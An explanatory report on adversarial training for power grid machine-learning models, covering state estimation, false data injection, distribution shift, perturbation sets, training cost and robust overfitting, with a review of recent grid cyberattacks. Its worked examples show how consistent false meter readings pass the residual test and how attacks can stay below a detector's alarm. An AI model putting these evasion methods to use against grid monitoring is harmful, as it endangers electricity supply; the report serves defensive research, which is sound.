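# Adversarial training and its limits in power grid models: robustness to false data and distribution shift

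## What do learning models do in a power grid, and how can their data go wrong?

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers over transmission and distribution lines, and supply has to match demand from second to second. Devices in substations measure voltages, currents and power flows and report them to a control centre every few seconds through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Software there uses the readings to estimate the state of the grid, and operators act on that estimate.

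Some power grid software now uses learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from past data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A model's answers are only as good as the match between its training data and the data it receives in use. That match can fail because someone falsifies the inputs or because the grid and its customers change. The best-known remedy for falsified inputs is adversarial training, which trains a model on the most harmful altered inputs that a search can find within stated limits.

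### Three tasks

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecasting | Past demand, weather forecasts, the calendar | Expected demand for each coming hour or day | Staff who schedule generators; energy traders |
| Fault diagnosis | Voltage and current recordings from relays and other sensors | Whether a fault has occurred, of what type, and where | Protection engineers, operators, repair crews |
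| Intrusion and false-data detection | Network traffic, meter readings, or both | An alarm, sometimes with the kind of attack | Security analysts and control-room operators |

Load forecasting is the oldest and most settled of these uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* lists neural networks for short-term forecasts among the first uses of machine learning in power systems. In *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, Zheng of ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid of the north-eastern United States, calls load forecasting the most successful application of the technology in grid operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also credits machine learning with more accurate forecasts and proposes using it to advise operators in real time. A forecast that is too low leaves the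 grid with too few generators running, and one that is too high wastes fuel.

A fault is an unwanted electrical path, such as a line touching a tree or another conductor. Protection relays, the devices that detect faults and isolate the damaged part, traditionally follow fixed rules. A learned model uses the same waveforms that relays measure to estimate the type and location of the fault. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) for the US Department of Energy, puts fault detection and protection first among the applications in the research literature.

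Detecting attacks involves two jobs, because the evidence is in different kinds of data. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Network headers record which devices communicate, how often and with what type of message. Payloads hold the values that the devices report. Physical measurements describe the grid itself, and the laws of power flow relate them to one another. If an attacker changes a value inside an otherwise normal message, the headers stay the same, so a model that reads only headers cannot detect the change. The paper's detector therefore combines 22 physical features with 12 network features, computed over half-second windows.

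### State estimation and the residual test

False-data detection builds on state estimation, a much older procedure that computes the grid's voltages and phase angles from many noisy, redundant measurements. A phase angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one node, or bus, is ahead of the voltage at another, and power flows from the bus that is ahead to the one that is behind. Software can use the voltages and angles to calculate the flow on every line. Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021), in *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, describe the result as a real-time database for the control centre's other programs, including those that predict what would happen if a line or generator failed.

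In its simplest form the model is linear:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown state variables and e the meters' errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, based on the layout of the lines and their impedances. Engineers call this the DC model. It covers only real power and approximates the full AC model, in which a nonlinear function h(x) replaces Hx.

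Since m exceeds n, no state will fit every noisy reading exactly. Weighted least squares picks the state that fits best, giving precise meters more say than imprecise ones:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the reciprocals of the meters' error variances. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the meter readings and the readings implied by the estimated state. Bad-data detection raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's error variance, follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so an engineer can set τ to give whatever false-alarm rate the operators will tolerate.

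A grid of three buses can show the test both working and failing. Three identical lines join the buses in a triangle, and each line has a meter. In suitable units, the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends, so f12 = θ1 − θ2, f23 = θ2 − θ3 and f13 = θ1 − θ3. It follows that f12 + f23 = f13 whatever the angles are. Only differences between angles matter, so θ1 can be set to zero. That leaves two unknowns and three readings, one more than the estimate needs.

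In this example, the true flows are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, in units of 100 megawatts, ignoring noise. Raising the reading on line 1–2 by 0.3 makes the readings 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, which break the rule by 0.3. Least squares with equal weights estimates the flows as 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, each 0.1 away from its reading. The length of the residual is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), about 0.17. If meter errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is about 0.04, so the alarm sounds. However, all three residuals are the same size, and with only one spare reading, there is no way to tell which meter is wrong.

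If f12 and f13 are both raised by 0.3, the readings become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. Since 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, some state of the grid fits them perfectly and the residual is zero. The control centre's screens then falsely show 60 megawatts of extra generation at bus 1 and 30 megawatts of extra demand at each of the other two buses.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Suppose an attacker adds a vector a to the readings, and a = Hc for some vector c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

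z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the triangle, c lowers both θ2 and θ3 by 0.3. The flaw does not lie in a badly chosen threshold. The test measures disagreement among the readings, and a set of lies that agree with one another produces none.

Liu and colleagues used the term "false data injection" only for changes of the form a = Hc. It now covers any deliberate alteration, crude or subtle, of measurements or other inputs that grid software relies on.

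More meters make this deception harder. If each bus of the triangle also has a meter measuring the power entering or leaving there, the same deception requires changing five of the six meters, since only the reading on line 2–3 stays true. In a large grid, the changes are more local. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test system with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that corrupting one chosen state variable required changing 10 meters in most cases.

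In the longer journal version of that paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) were more cautious about what this means for a working grid. The attacker needs the current layout of the system, which normally only the control centre has and which changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice something wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large systems, which limits what an attack designed with it can achieve. However, Hoque and colleagues show that an attacker who computes false readings from the full AC equations, as h(xₐ) − h(x) for some false state xₐ, also leaves the AC residual unchanged. A real grid is therefore protected mostly by the difficulty of getting the necessary knowledge and access.

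### Four ways for data to go wrong

Random error is the least serious data problem. Every meter is slightly off, but the errors are mostly independent, so estimation from redundant readings averages much of them away. The residual test suits this kind of error, and it also catches the occasional broken meter.

Data go missing when links or sensors fail or messages are lost. A learned model usually needs a number in every input slot, so software fills the gap with the last known value or an average. The filled value may be plausible by itself but inconsistent with the other inputs, giving the model a combination that never occurred in training.

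Deliberate falsification differs from both because an attacker chooses the error, picking the direction that does the most harm, while noise varies in all directions. A model can therefore tolerate large random errors and still fail on a small, deliberately chosen one. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, within stated limits, to make a model err.

With distribution shift the data are correct, and it is the model that no longer fits them. The term covers any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and in a grid the difference takes several forms:

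- The inputs alone may move. A heatwave hotter than any in the training years leaves the forecaster with no examples to go on, even if customers respond to heat as they always have.
- The relation between inputs and the right answer may change over time, which is concept drift. After a neighbourhood installs solar panels, the same sunny noon brings a much lower demand on the grid.
- The mix of cases may change, for instance when a rare type of fault becomes common.
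- Operators may switch lines in or out. That changes H, and with it the way all the affected meters move together.

Liu and colleagues count frequent changes in the grid's layout among the attacker's difficulties, but these changes also make a detector's training data outdated.

These problems need different fixes, but they can look alike from the control room. An unexpected fall in reported demand might come from a broken meter, a holiday, a new solar farm or an attack. Retraining on recent data is the natural response to concept drift, but if those data are false, the model learns false patterns.

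### Who attacks, when, and to what end

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), and most research on grids follows its distinctions. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings and can calculate which change to an input will raise the model's error most. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must probe the model from outside or practise on a substitute. Practising on a substitute can work because an input that causes errors in one neural network often causes them in another trained for the same job.

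An attacker on a power grid may know the learned model, the physical system, or both. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows both. The model it studies is a neural network that runs beside the residual test and classifies sets of readings as legitimate or false. The attacker has full access to this network, knows H, and controls more than m − n meters, the number beyond which a consistent injection always exists. (In the triangle, that means any two meters.) The attacker must also finish the calculation within one SCADA sampling period, around two to four seconds. Li and colleagues justify these generous assumptions on the grounds that people who attack power systems tend to have considerable resources. Few real intruders will have all of these advantages, but testing against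 such an attacker is useful because a defence that holds will also hold against anyone with the same access and less knowledge, while one that stops a weak attacker may still fail against a strong one.

The effect of tampering also depends on when it happens. If someone alters the inputs to a model already in use, the damage lasts as long as the alteration does. Altering the data the model learns from, called data poisoning, does damage that stays in the model until somebody retrains it on clean data.

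Attacks on integrity aim to make data or a model's answers wrong, while attacks on availability aim to make them late, missing or useless. (Attacks on confidentiality, which steal data, do not by themselves make a model err.) Reda and colleagues rank availability as by far the most critical security goal for a grid's stability, with integrity second. Research on learned models has mostly put integrity first, focusing on false values that slip past a detector and giving much less attention to cut links.

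### How to measure error

Forecasters usually report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is each hour's absolute difference between forecast and actual demand, divided by that hour's actual demand and averaged over all hours. A forecast of 950 megawatts for an hour when demand turns out to be 1,000 has an error of 5 percent. MAPE treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, though they affect a grid differently, and it becomes very large when actual demand is close to zero, as can happen in a district with many solar panels.

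Evaluating a detector requires at least two measures, recall (the share of real attacks that raise an alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of normal cases that raise one). Recall depends heavily on the kind of attack, so a single average can hide a failure. Hoque and colleagues' traffic-only detector was tested on recorded traffic in IEC-104, a protocol that substations use to exchange readings and commands. Its recall was 0.87 to 0.98 for attacks that change the structure of the traffic, but only 0.11 to 0.35 for attacks that change only the values.

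False-alarm rates deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Hoque and colleagues compare several detectors at a target rate of 5 percent, which is reasonable for research. But a control centre that takes a reading every four seconds takes 21,600 a day, so a 5 percent rate would produce 1,080 false alarms daily.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: twice their product, divided by their sum. It is high only when both are. But precision, and F1 with it, depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Take a detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On a test set of 5,000 attacks and 5,000 normal cases its F1 score is 0.92. On a set of 100 attacks and 9,900 normal cases, which is still far more attacks than any utility expects, the same detector gives 90 true alarms and 495 false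 ones, and its F1 score is 0.26. Plain accuracy is worse still as a guide, since a detector that never sounds an alarm would be right 99 percent of the time on that second set. (Clean accuracy, a term common in this research, is a model's performance on data that nobody has altered.)

When there are several kinds of attack or fault, macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones. The score also depends on how researchers split their data. Hoque and colleagues' detector had a macro-F1 of 0.96 when they shuffled the data before dividing them into training and test sets, and 0.88 ± 0.06 when they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones. Shuffling puts nearly identical neighbouring moments in both sets, which inflates the score, and it hides any shift over time. The recordings lasted only minutes for each class, so the experiment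 is weak evidence of how a detector's performance changes over months, but a drop within minutes is still a good reason to distrust any score from shuffled data.

### The record of attacks on real grids

In December 2015, a cyberattack by Sandworm, a group that researchers link to the Russian state, left around 230,000 people in Ukraine without power for a couple of hours, according to TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage*.

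In the best-documented recent case, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025, along with a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, published its findings a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. At the farms, the attackers disabled controllers, protection relays, operators' computers and communication devices, many of which still had their default passwords. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but generation continued, and CERT Polska judged that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish system. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase the plant's data.

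In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, had also been attacked in December. The intruders did stop a steam turbine there, but only briefly and without interrupting the heat supply. The UK and the European Union have since blamed the Polish attack on Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

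Reports of other cases from 2026 are less detailed. A US cyber operation cut the power in much of Caracas on 3 January, according to unnamed American officials cited by the New York Times and then by La Tercera's *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela*; most residents lost power for minutes, some for up to 36 hours. In July a small British generator was offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) repeats press reports of Iranian involvement, but the minister responsible confirmed only a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator". Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that US court records describe a years-long, China-backed campaign whose targets included power companies.

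None of these incidents is known to have targeted a learned model or involved false readings built to pass the residual test. The attackers in Poland broke equipment but, as far as anyone has established, did not try to feed it false data. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that Dragos, a security company that studied the attack, could not tell whether the attackers had tried to send operating commands.

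That is weak evidence that such attacks never happen. The intruders in Poland wiped logs, the Venezuelan and British cases have no public technical account, and a forecast that an attacker had altered would look much like an ordinary bad forecast. Still, the case for defending learned models against adversarial examples rests for now on experiments, most of them on simulated grids. The Polish attack would have caused a simpler problem for a learned model, since any forecaster that relied on live readings from those farms would have lost data from about 30 sites at once.

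## How does adversarial training work, and what changes for grid data?

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that turn inputs into an answer, to minimize the average loss, or error, on past data. A low average loss gives little protection against falsified inputs, because past data contain few examples of deliberate changes. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that any permitted change to its inputs could cause, then adjusts the weights to lower the average of these losses.

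Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, θ is the weights, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The vector δ is a change to the input, and the perturbation set S contains the changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack.

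If the final value is low, no change in S can do much harm, even one that nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it holds only if the true maximum has been found. In a neural network, a search usually finds a bad case without proving that it is the worst one, so a robustness certificate requires other methods.

### One round of training

For a load forecaster, one round of adversarial training goes like this:

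1. The training program draws a batch of past days, each with its inputs and the demand that followed.
2. It adds a small random change to each day's inputs.
3. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. For each input, the gradient shows whether a slightly higher value would make the forecast worse or better, and how quickly.
4. It moves every input a small step in the harmful direction.
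5. If the total change is now outside the perturbation set, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted change. Where each input may move by at most ε, this means cutting off whatever exceeds ε. The program then repeats steps 3 to 5 several times.
6. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the true demand as the target.

The next round needs a new search, because the change that did the most harm under the old weights may do little under the new ones. Researchers call the search projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 40 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

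Keeping the true demand as the target makes sense because falsifying the record of yesterday's demand does not change how much electricity people will use tomorrow. But a false-data detector should classify any set of readings an attacker has altered as "false", even if the readings look normal, and Li and colleagues label them that way in training.

An older and cheaper search takes only one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

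x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the worst change for a linear model with a limit of ε on each input. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the gradient can change direction as the input changes, and training on it can fail. With large ε, Mądry and colleagues' networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that the one-step method produces and had no resistance to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this problem catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's robustness to multi-step attacks can fall abruptly from its peak to nearly zero during one-step training. A grid model trained and tested only on one-step attacks may therefore look robust when it is not.

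Adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the inputs because training with random noise gives little protection against them. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier got 89.4 percent of one-step adversarial examples wrong after ordinary training, 17.9 percent after adversarial training, and 86.2 or 90.4 percent after training with random noise of the same size, depending on the type of noise. Random changes to many inputs mostly cancel out, so the model is rarely trained on a harmful combination.

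### A forecaster small enough to check by hand

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the worst case depends on. Two linear models predict the next hour's demand from the last two hourly readings. Model A extrapolates the trend by multiplying the latest reading by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 times the previous one. Model B averages the two readings, giving each a weight of 0.5. On clean data, A's average absolute error is 20 megawatts and B's is 25.

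Suppose an attacker can move each reading by up to ε. A change δ shifts the forecast by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The shift is largest when every reading moves by the full ε in the direction that its weight's sign dictates, which gives ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The attacker pushes the forecast further the way it is already wrong, so if the clean error is e, the worst absolute error is

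|e| + ε‖w‖₁

‖w‖₁ is 2.6 for A and 1.0 for B. With ε at 10 megawatts, an attacker who raises the latest reading and lowers the earlier one can move A's forecast by 18 + 8 = 26 megawatts, which brings its average worst-case error to 46. The attacker can move B's forecast by at most 10 megawatts, for an average worst-case error of 35. The two models' errors are equal where 20 + 2.6ε = 25 + 1.0ε, at an ε of about 3.1 megawatts, and A is better below that. A's accuracy comes from using the difference between two readings, which a small falsification can distort badly.

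Because ‖w‖₁ is the same for every hour, adversarial training of a linear forecaster on absolute error is ordinary training plus a fixed penalty on large weights, which statisticians have long used for other reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a similar penalty for logistic regression, a simple classifier, but theirs can fade once the model is confident enough, while the forecaster's never does. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so training them this way requires a search for the worst-case input changes.

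The choice between A and B in this example also depends heavily on how much harm rare large errors cause. If attacks of 10 megawatts occurred in a share p of all hours, A's average error would be 20 + 26p and B's 25 + 10p, so B would have the lower average only if attacks occurred in more than 31 percent of hours, which no utility expects. B might still be the right choice for a grid with 40 megawatts of spare capacity, because A's error under attack exceeds that reserve and B's does not.

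Most training programs mix the two aims. Goodfellow and colleagues minimise

α · (clean loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on altered data)

with α at 0.5, a first guess that worked well enough for them not to explore others. In the linear example the mixture comes to |e| + (1 − α)ε‖w‖₁, so setting α to 0.5 has the same effect as halving ε, and A remains the better choice up to 6.25 megawatts instead of 3.1. Two teams that report training at the same ε may thus have trained against quite different threats.

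Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, use three loss terms: one for clean data, one for the attack that raises the forecast most, and one for the attack that lowers it most. They weight the three equally, but suggest unequal weights where one direction is much more damaging.

### Why the weight update usually works

The update in step 6 treats the harmful input change as fixed, although adjusting the weights also alters which change is worst. Danskin's theorem (1967) justifies this shortcut under certain conditions. If the training program has found the worst change, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss with that change held fixed.

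One set of conditions, given in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), requires a closed and bounded perturbation set and a loss that is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights. A neural network's loss is not convex. Mądry and colleagues rely on a version for smooth functions and acknowledge that their networks do not meet its conditions either. The networks contain units with a kink in their response, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can misdirect training if the search stops far short of the true worst case.

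Even a perfect search for adversarial examples would not remove the problem. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which a descent step using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces this to relying on a single adversarial example, because making the model less sensitive to one change can make it more sensitive to another.

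When a forecast is exactly right for some hour, pushing it up and pushing it down do equal harm. A training update against only the upward push lowers the forecast, so a downward push can then cause a larger error. Xu and Teng's loss happens to avoid this problem by including both directions.

Ordinary PGD training works better in practice than the theory predicts. Latorre and colleagues concede that it still beats their own corrected method on one common type of network, and that current theory cannot explain why. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training. However, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating between attack and update may never converge,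 even when the classifier is linear and a robust solution exists. Danskin's theorem is a good reason to try the method, but the only way to tell whether it worked is to attack the trained model.

### Why limits made for images suit grid data badly

Most image research limits each pixel's change to ε so that a person looking at the picture won't notice the difference. The set of all changes within such a limit is a norm ball. Nobody inspects meter readings by eye, and the limit fits grid data badly for several reasons.

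Grid measurements obey the laws of power flow. In the triangle of three buses, raising one reading by 0.3 set off the residual test, while raising the right two together did not. A limit of 0.3 per reading permits both. Only a small fraction of the changes within that limit satisfy f12 + f23 = f13, so a model trained against all of them trains mostly on attacks that the much older residual test already stops. The limit also excludes large consistent changes, which the residual test misses. Li and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to distort the estimated state as much as possible has no reason to keep the change small.

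An attacker also can't alter every input. Xu and Teng's forecaster takes six weather inputs and several that encode the month, date and time. Xu and Teng treat the month, date and time as fixed because an operator can verify them. Training against a false hour of the day would reduce accuracy without protecting the model from a real attack.

Grid inputs also have different units, so temperature in degrees, humidity in percent and demand in megawatts cannot share one ε. The usual remedy is to rescale each input to run from 0 to 1, as Xu and Teng do with the weather, but the same ε still means different things for different inputs. If temperatures in the data run from 0 to 40 °C, an ε of 0.1 lets an attacker change a temperature by 4 °C, which an operator could spot by checking any other weather service. A wind speed changed by the same rescaled amount might go unnoticed.

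Anand and Pappas (2026) argue in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* that the risk of detection is mostly what limits a real attacker. A large undetected change is more useful to the attacker than a small one that sets off an alarm, so the size of the change is often the wrong thing to restrict.

### Four perturbation sets

| Perturbation set | Changes it allows | Best suited to | Main weakness |
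|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Every input moves by up to ε | Inputs that no physical law ties together | Includes changes that simple checks catch; leaves out large consistent ones |
| Physics-consistent changes | Readings move together as power flow requires | False-data detection | Depends on the grid's current layout; has no natural size limit |
| Blocked inputs | Some inputs go missing and software fills the gaps | Lost links, failed sensors, attacks on availability | Covers no false values |
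| Changes below a detector's alarm | Anything that leaves the alarm silent | Models that run beside a detector | Assumes one particular detector and threshold |

Li and colleagues use physics-consistent changes. They calculate a gradient as PGD does, discard its values for meters the attacker does not control, and adjust the rest to satisfy the grid's equations. To do this, they keep the gradient's values for some meters and calculate the others from them. In the triangle, the readings on lines 1–2 and 2–3 could change freely, and the reading on line 1–3 would have to change by the sum of those two changes.

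Consistent changes to the readings can be of any size, so a worst case may not exist, and Danskin's theorem does not cover an unbounded set. Li and colleagues therefore stop the search once the altered readings deceive the detector or the search reaches a step limit. This produces successful attacks to train on, though not necessarily the most harmful ones. The set of consistent changes also shifts whenever operators switch a line.

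Blocked inputs require a different kind of search because each input is either present or missing, so the search can't move in small steps. Xu and Teng assume that the attacker chooses which weather values to block and that the operator's software replaces each missing value with zero or the average. They find the most damaging choice with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method for problems with yes-or-no decisions, which works here because their neural network is made of straight-line pieces. Six weather inputs give only 64 combinations, few enough to try one by one, but the number doubles with each added input.

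Blocking messages is easier for an attacker than falsifying them, because the attacker doesn't have to rewrite them and send them on. Blocking also resembles ordinary equipment failure, so training against it is useful even if no one attacks.

Anand and Pappas base their fourth kind of set on a detector's alarm. Their search raises the forecast error step by step and stops just before the detector's score passes the alarm threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets larger attacks stay hidden, so the possible size of a hidden attack depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. One of their detectors gives four or five false alarms a month. They assume the attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and the threshold.

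Such a set can contain very large changes. Anand and Pappas describe attacks that build up inside the forecaster while the signal the detector examines stays small. Any limit on total size would rule out these attacks. They report that training within the alarm's limits made the forecaster about 10 percent more robust than training with a conventional limit on the inputs. But they measured robustness as error per unit of attack size, and the attacks they compared differed greatly in size, so the result does not show which set produces the better forecaster.

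These sets can also be combined. A false-data detector could train on changes that satisfy the power-flow equations, affect only meters without strong protection, and do not trigger a second alarm. Each extra condition makes the training more relevant to the grid, but also makes it rely more on the engineers having judged the attacker correctly.

### Training on fixed templates

Some work on power grids uses the name "adversarial training" for a simpler procedure. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, state the min-max goal, but their training program alters the past data once, before training starts, instead of searching for a worst case. It uses one of three templates: a scaling attack multiplies a run of readings by a constant, a ramping attack raises readings gradually and then lets them fall back,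 and a random attack scales readings picked at random.

Tang and colleagues justify this by arguing that repeating the search in every round is slow, and that someone attacking a forecaster hardly needs optimisation, since any change in the inputs changes the output. The second argument also applies to images, where any change in the pixels alters a classifier's scores a little. But changes differ in how much harm they do, and the two linear forecasters show why a template can miss this. Suppose both readings are 1,000 megawatts and a scaling attack raises them by 1 percent. Model A's forecast moves by 18 − 8 = 10 megawatts, and Model B's also moves by 10. The models look equally robust on this template, although a change of the same size chosen to do the most harm moves A's forecast by 26 megawatts.

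This procedure is more accurately called data augmentation, which means adding altered copies to the training data. It takes little compute, and the templates resemble crude tampering or a badly calibrated meter. Tang and colleagues found that training on any one template also helped against the other two, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond the exact pattern used in training. They did not test attacks that use the model's own gradients, so their results are not evidence about those attacks.

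### Computing cost

Each PGD step requires a gradient calculation that takes about as long as an ordinary weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as long with seven steps and about 41 times as long with 40. Conditions specific to the grid add to this time. Li and colleagues trained a detector for a simulated 118-bus grid on the same computer both ways, which took around 650 seconds with adversarial training and 10 seconds with normal training. They conclude that adversarial training is impractical for large systems.

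That conclusion seems too strong on this evidence. Eleven minutes on a desktop computer is a short time for a utility, and adversarial training doesn't add work once the detector is in use. Training time could still matter for much larger models, or for models that need frequent retraining because the grid keeps changing. It also depends on the software. Solving Xu and Teng's blocking problem for all 32,000 examples took about half an hour per pass through the data when they were handled one at a time, and 1.7 minutes when many were handled at once. Over the 150 passes of their training, that adds up to roughly three days for the first method and about four hours for the second.

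### The price in clean accuracy

A model that must give the right answer for a whole region around each example has less freedom to fit the examples themselves. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2 percent of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3 percent after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8 percent correctly under the strongest attack they tried with full knowledge of the network. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2 to 98.8 percent, and accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3 percent.

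How much accuracy adversarial training sacrifices depends partly on the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks learned nothing useful from PGD training and gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) summarizes later studies that also found robustness to be far more sensitive than ordinary accuracy to a model's size and design. Grid research often uses small networks. Xu and Teng's forecaster, for example, has three hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 units. When adversarial training of a network that small gives poor results, the network's size may be as much the cause as the method, so a larger network is worth trying first.

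Adversarial training can also make forecasting models less accurate on clean data. MAPE on clean data rose by about one percentage point in Xu and Teng's experiment and by about two in the settings that Tang and colleagues chose. But Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier made fewer errors on clean data after adversarial training (0.84 percent, down from 0.94). Anand and Pappas' forecaster also improved slightly, which they attribute to reduced overfitting, the tendency to learn accidental features of the training data along with the real pattern. Adversarial training may therefore improve accuracy on clean data when a model overfits and the permitted changes are small.

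### Overfitting to the attack

Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which further training keeps lowering the error on attacked training examples while the error on attacked test examples rises. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes this as a central failure of the method and reports that two common remedies, stopping early and averaging the weights from different stages of training, only partly solve it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the min-max objective and gives the attacker and defender different loss functions, which eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments.

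Stopping early remains the simplest precaution. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 and found that error on clean validation data (examples set aside for deciding when to stop) had levelled off while error on attacked validation data was still changing. A grid team that watches only clean error could therefore stop at the wrong time. A forecaster's validation data should also come from later months than its training data, because shuffled data would make its error look too low, just as they inflate a detector's score.

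A shortage of data widens the gap between training and test results. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need significantly more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple settings. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) found that adversarial training can leave a model less robust than ordinary training does when examples are few and the changes to the inputs are large enough for a person to notice. Both conditions may apply to power grids, because fault and attack records are scarce and physically consistent false data can differ greatly from the true measurements. Simulation can supply more examples, but only of the faults and attacks its designers included.

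### Attacks that training did not cover

Robustness to one size of attack carries over poorly to others. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that models trained against weak attacks fail under strong ones, while models trained against strong attacks lose accuracy on clean data and under weak attacks. Training a separate model for each level works, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of levels. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with ε at 0.3 held up at every smaller value but lost accuracy sharply just above 0.3. A grid model needs testing against attacks well beyond its training limit, because that limit is a guess about how large a real attack will be.

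Changing the type of error in the input data can harm a model's performance as much as changing the error's size. Training on small errors in every reading does not expose a model to a missing temperature. One response is to train on several kinds of attack together, but this requires more computing and often reduces accuracy on clean data.

Progress on natural changes is more encouraging. *Generalist++* (2025) tested adversarially trained image classifiers on distortions absent from their training, such as blur and altered brightness, and its method consistently did better than other forms of adversarial training. However, altered brightness differs greatly from a heatwave or a new solar farm. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses such changes more directly because it guards against shifts in the data as a whole instead of in single inputs.

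Adversarial training can also help an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that adversarial examples built on adversarially trained models deceived other models more often than those built on ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2014. Examples built on their adversarially trained classifier caused a 40.9 percent error rate in the ordinary one, while examples built on the ordinary classifier caused a 19.6 percent error rate in the adversarially trained one. A black-box attacker who builds examples on a substitute model would therefore do well to train that substitute adversarially first. A utility that publishes its own adversarially trained model, or shares it with a supplier, may be giving that attacker a better tool against neighbouring utilities whose models have had only ordinary training.

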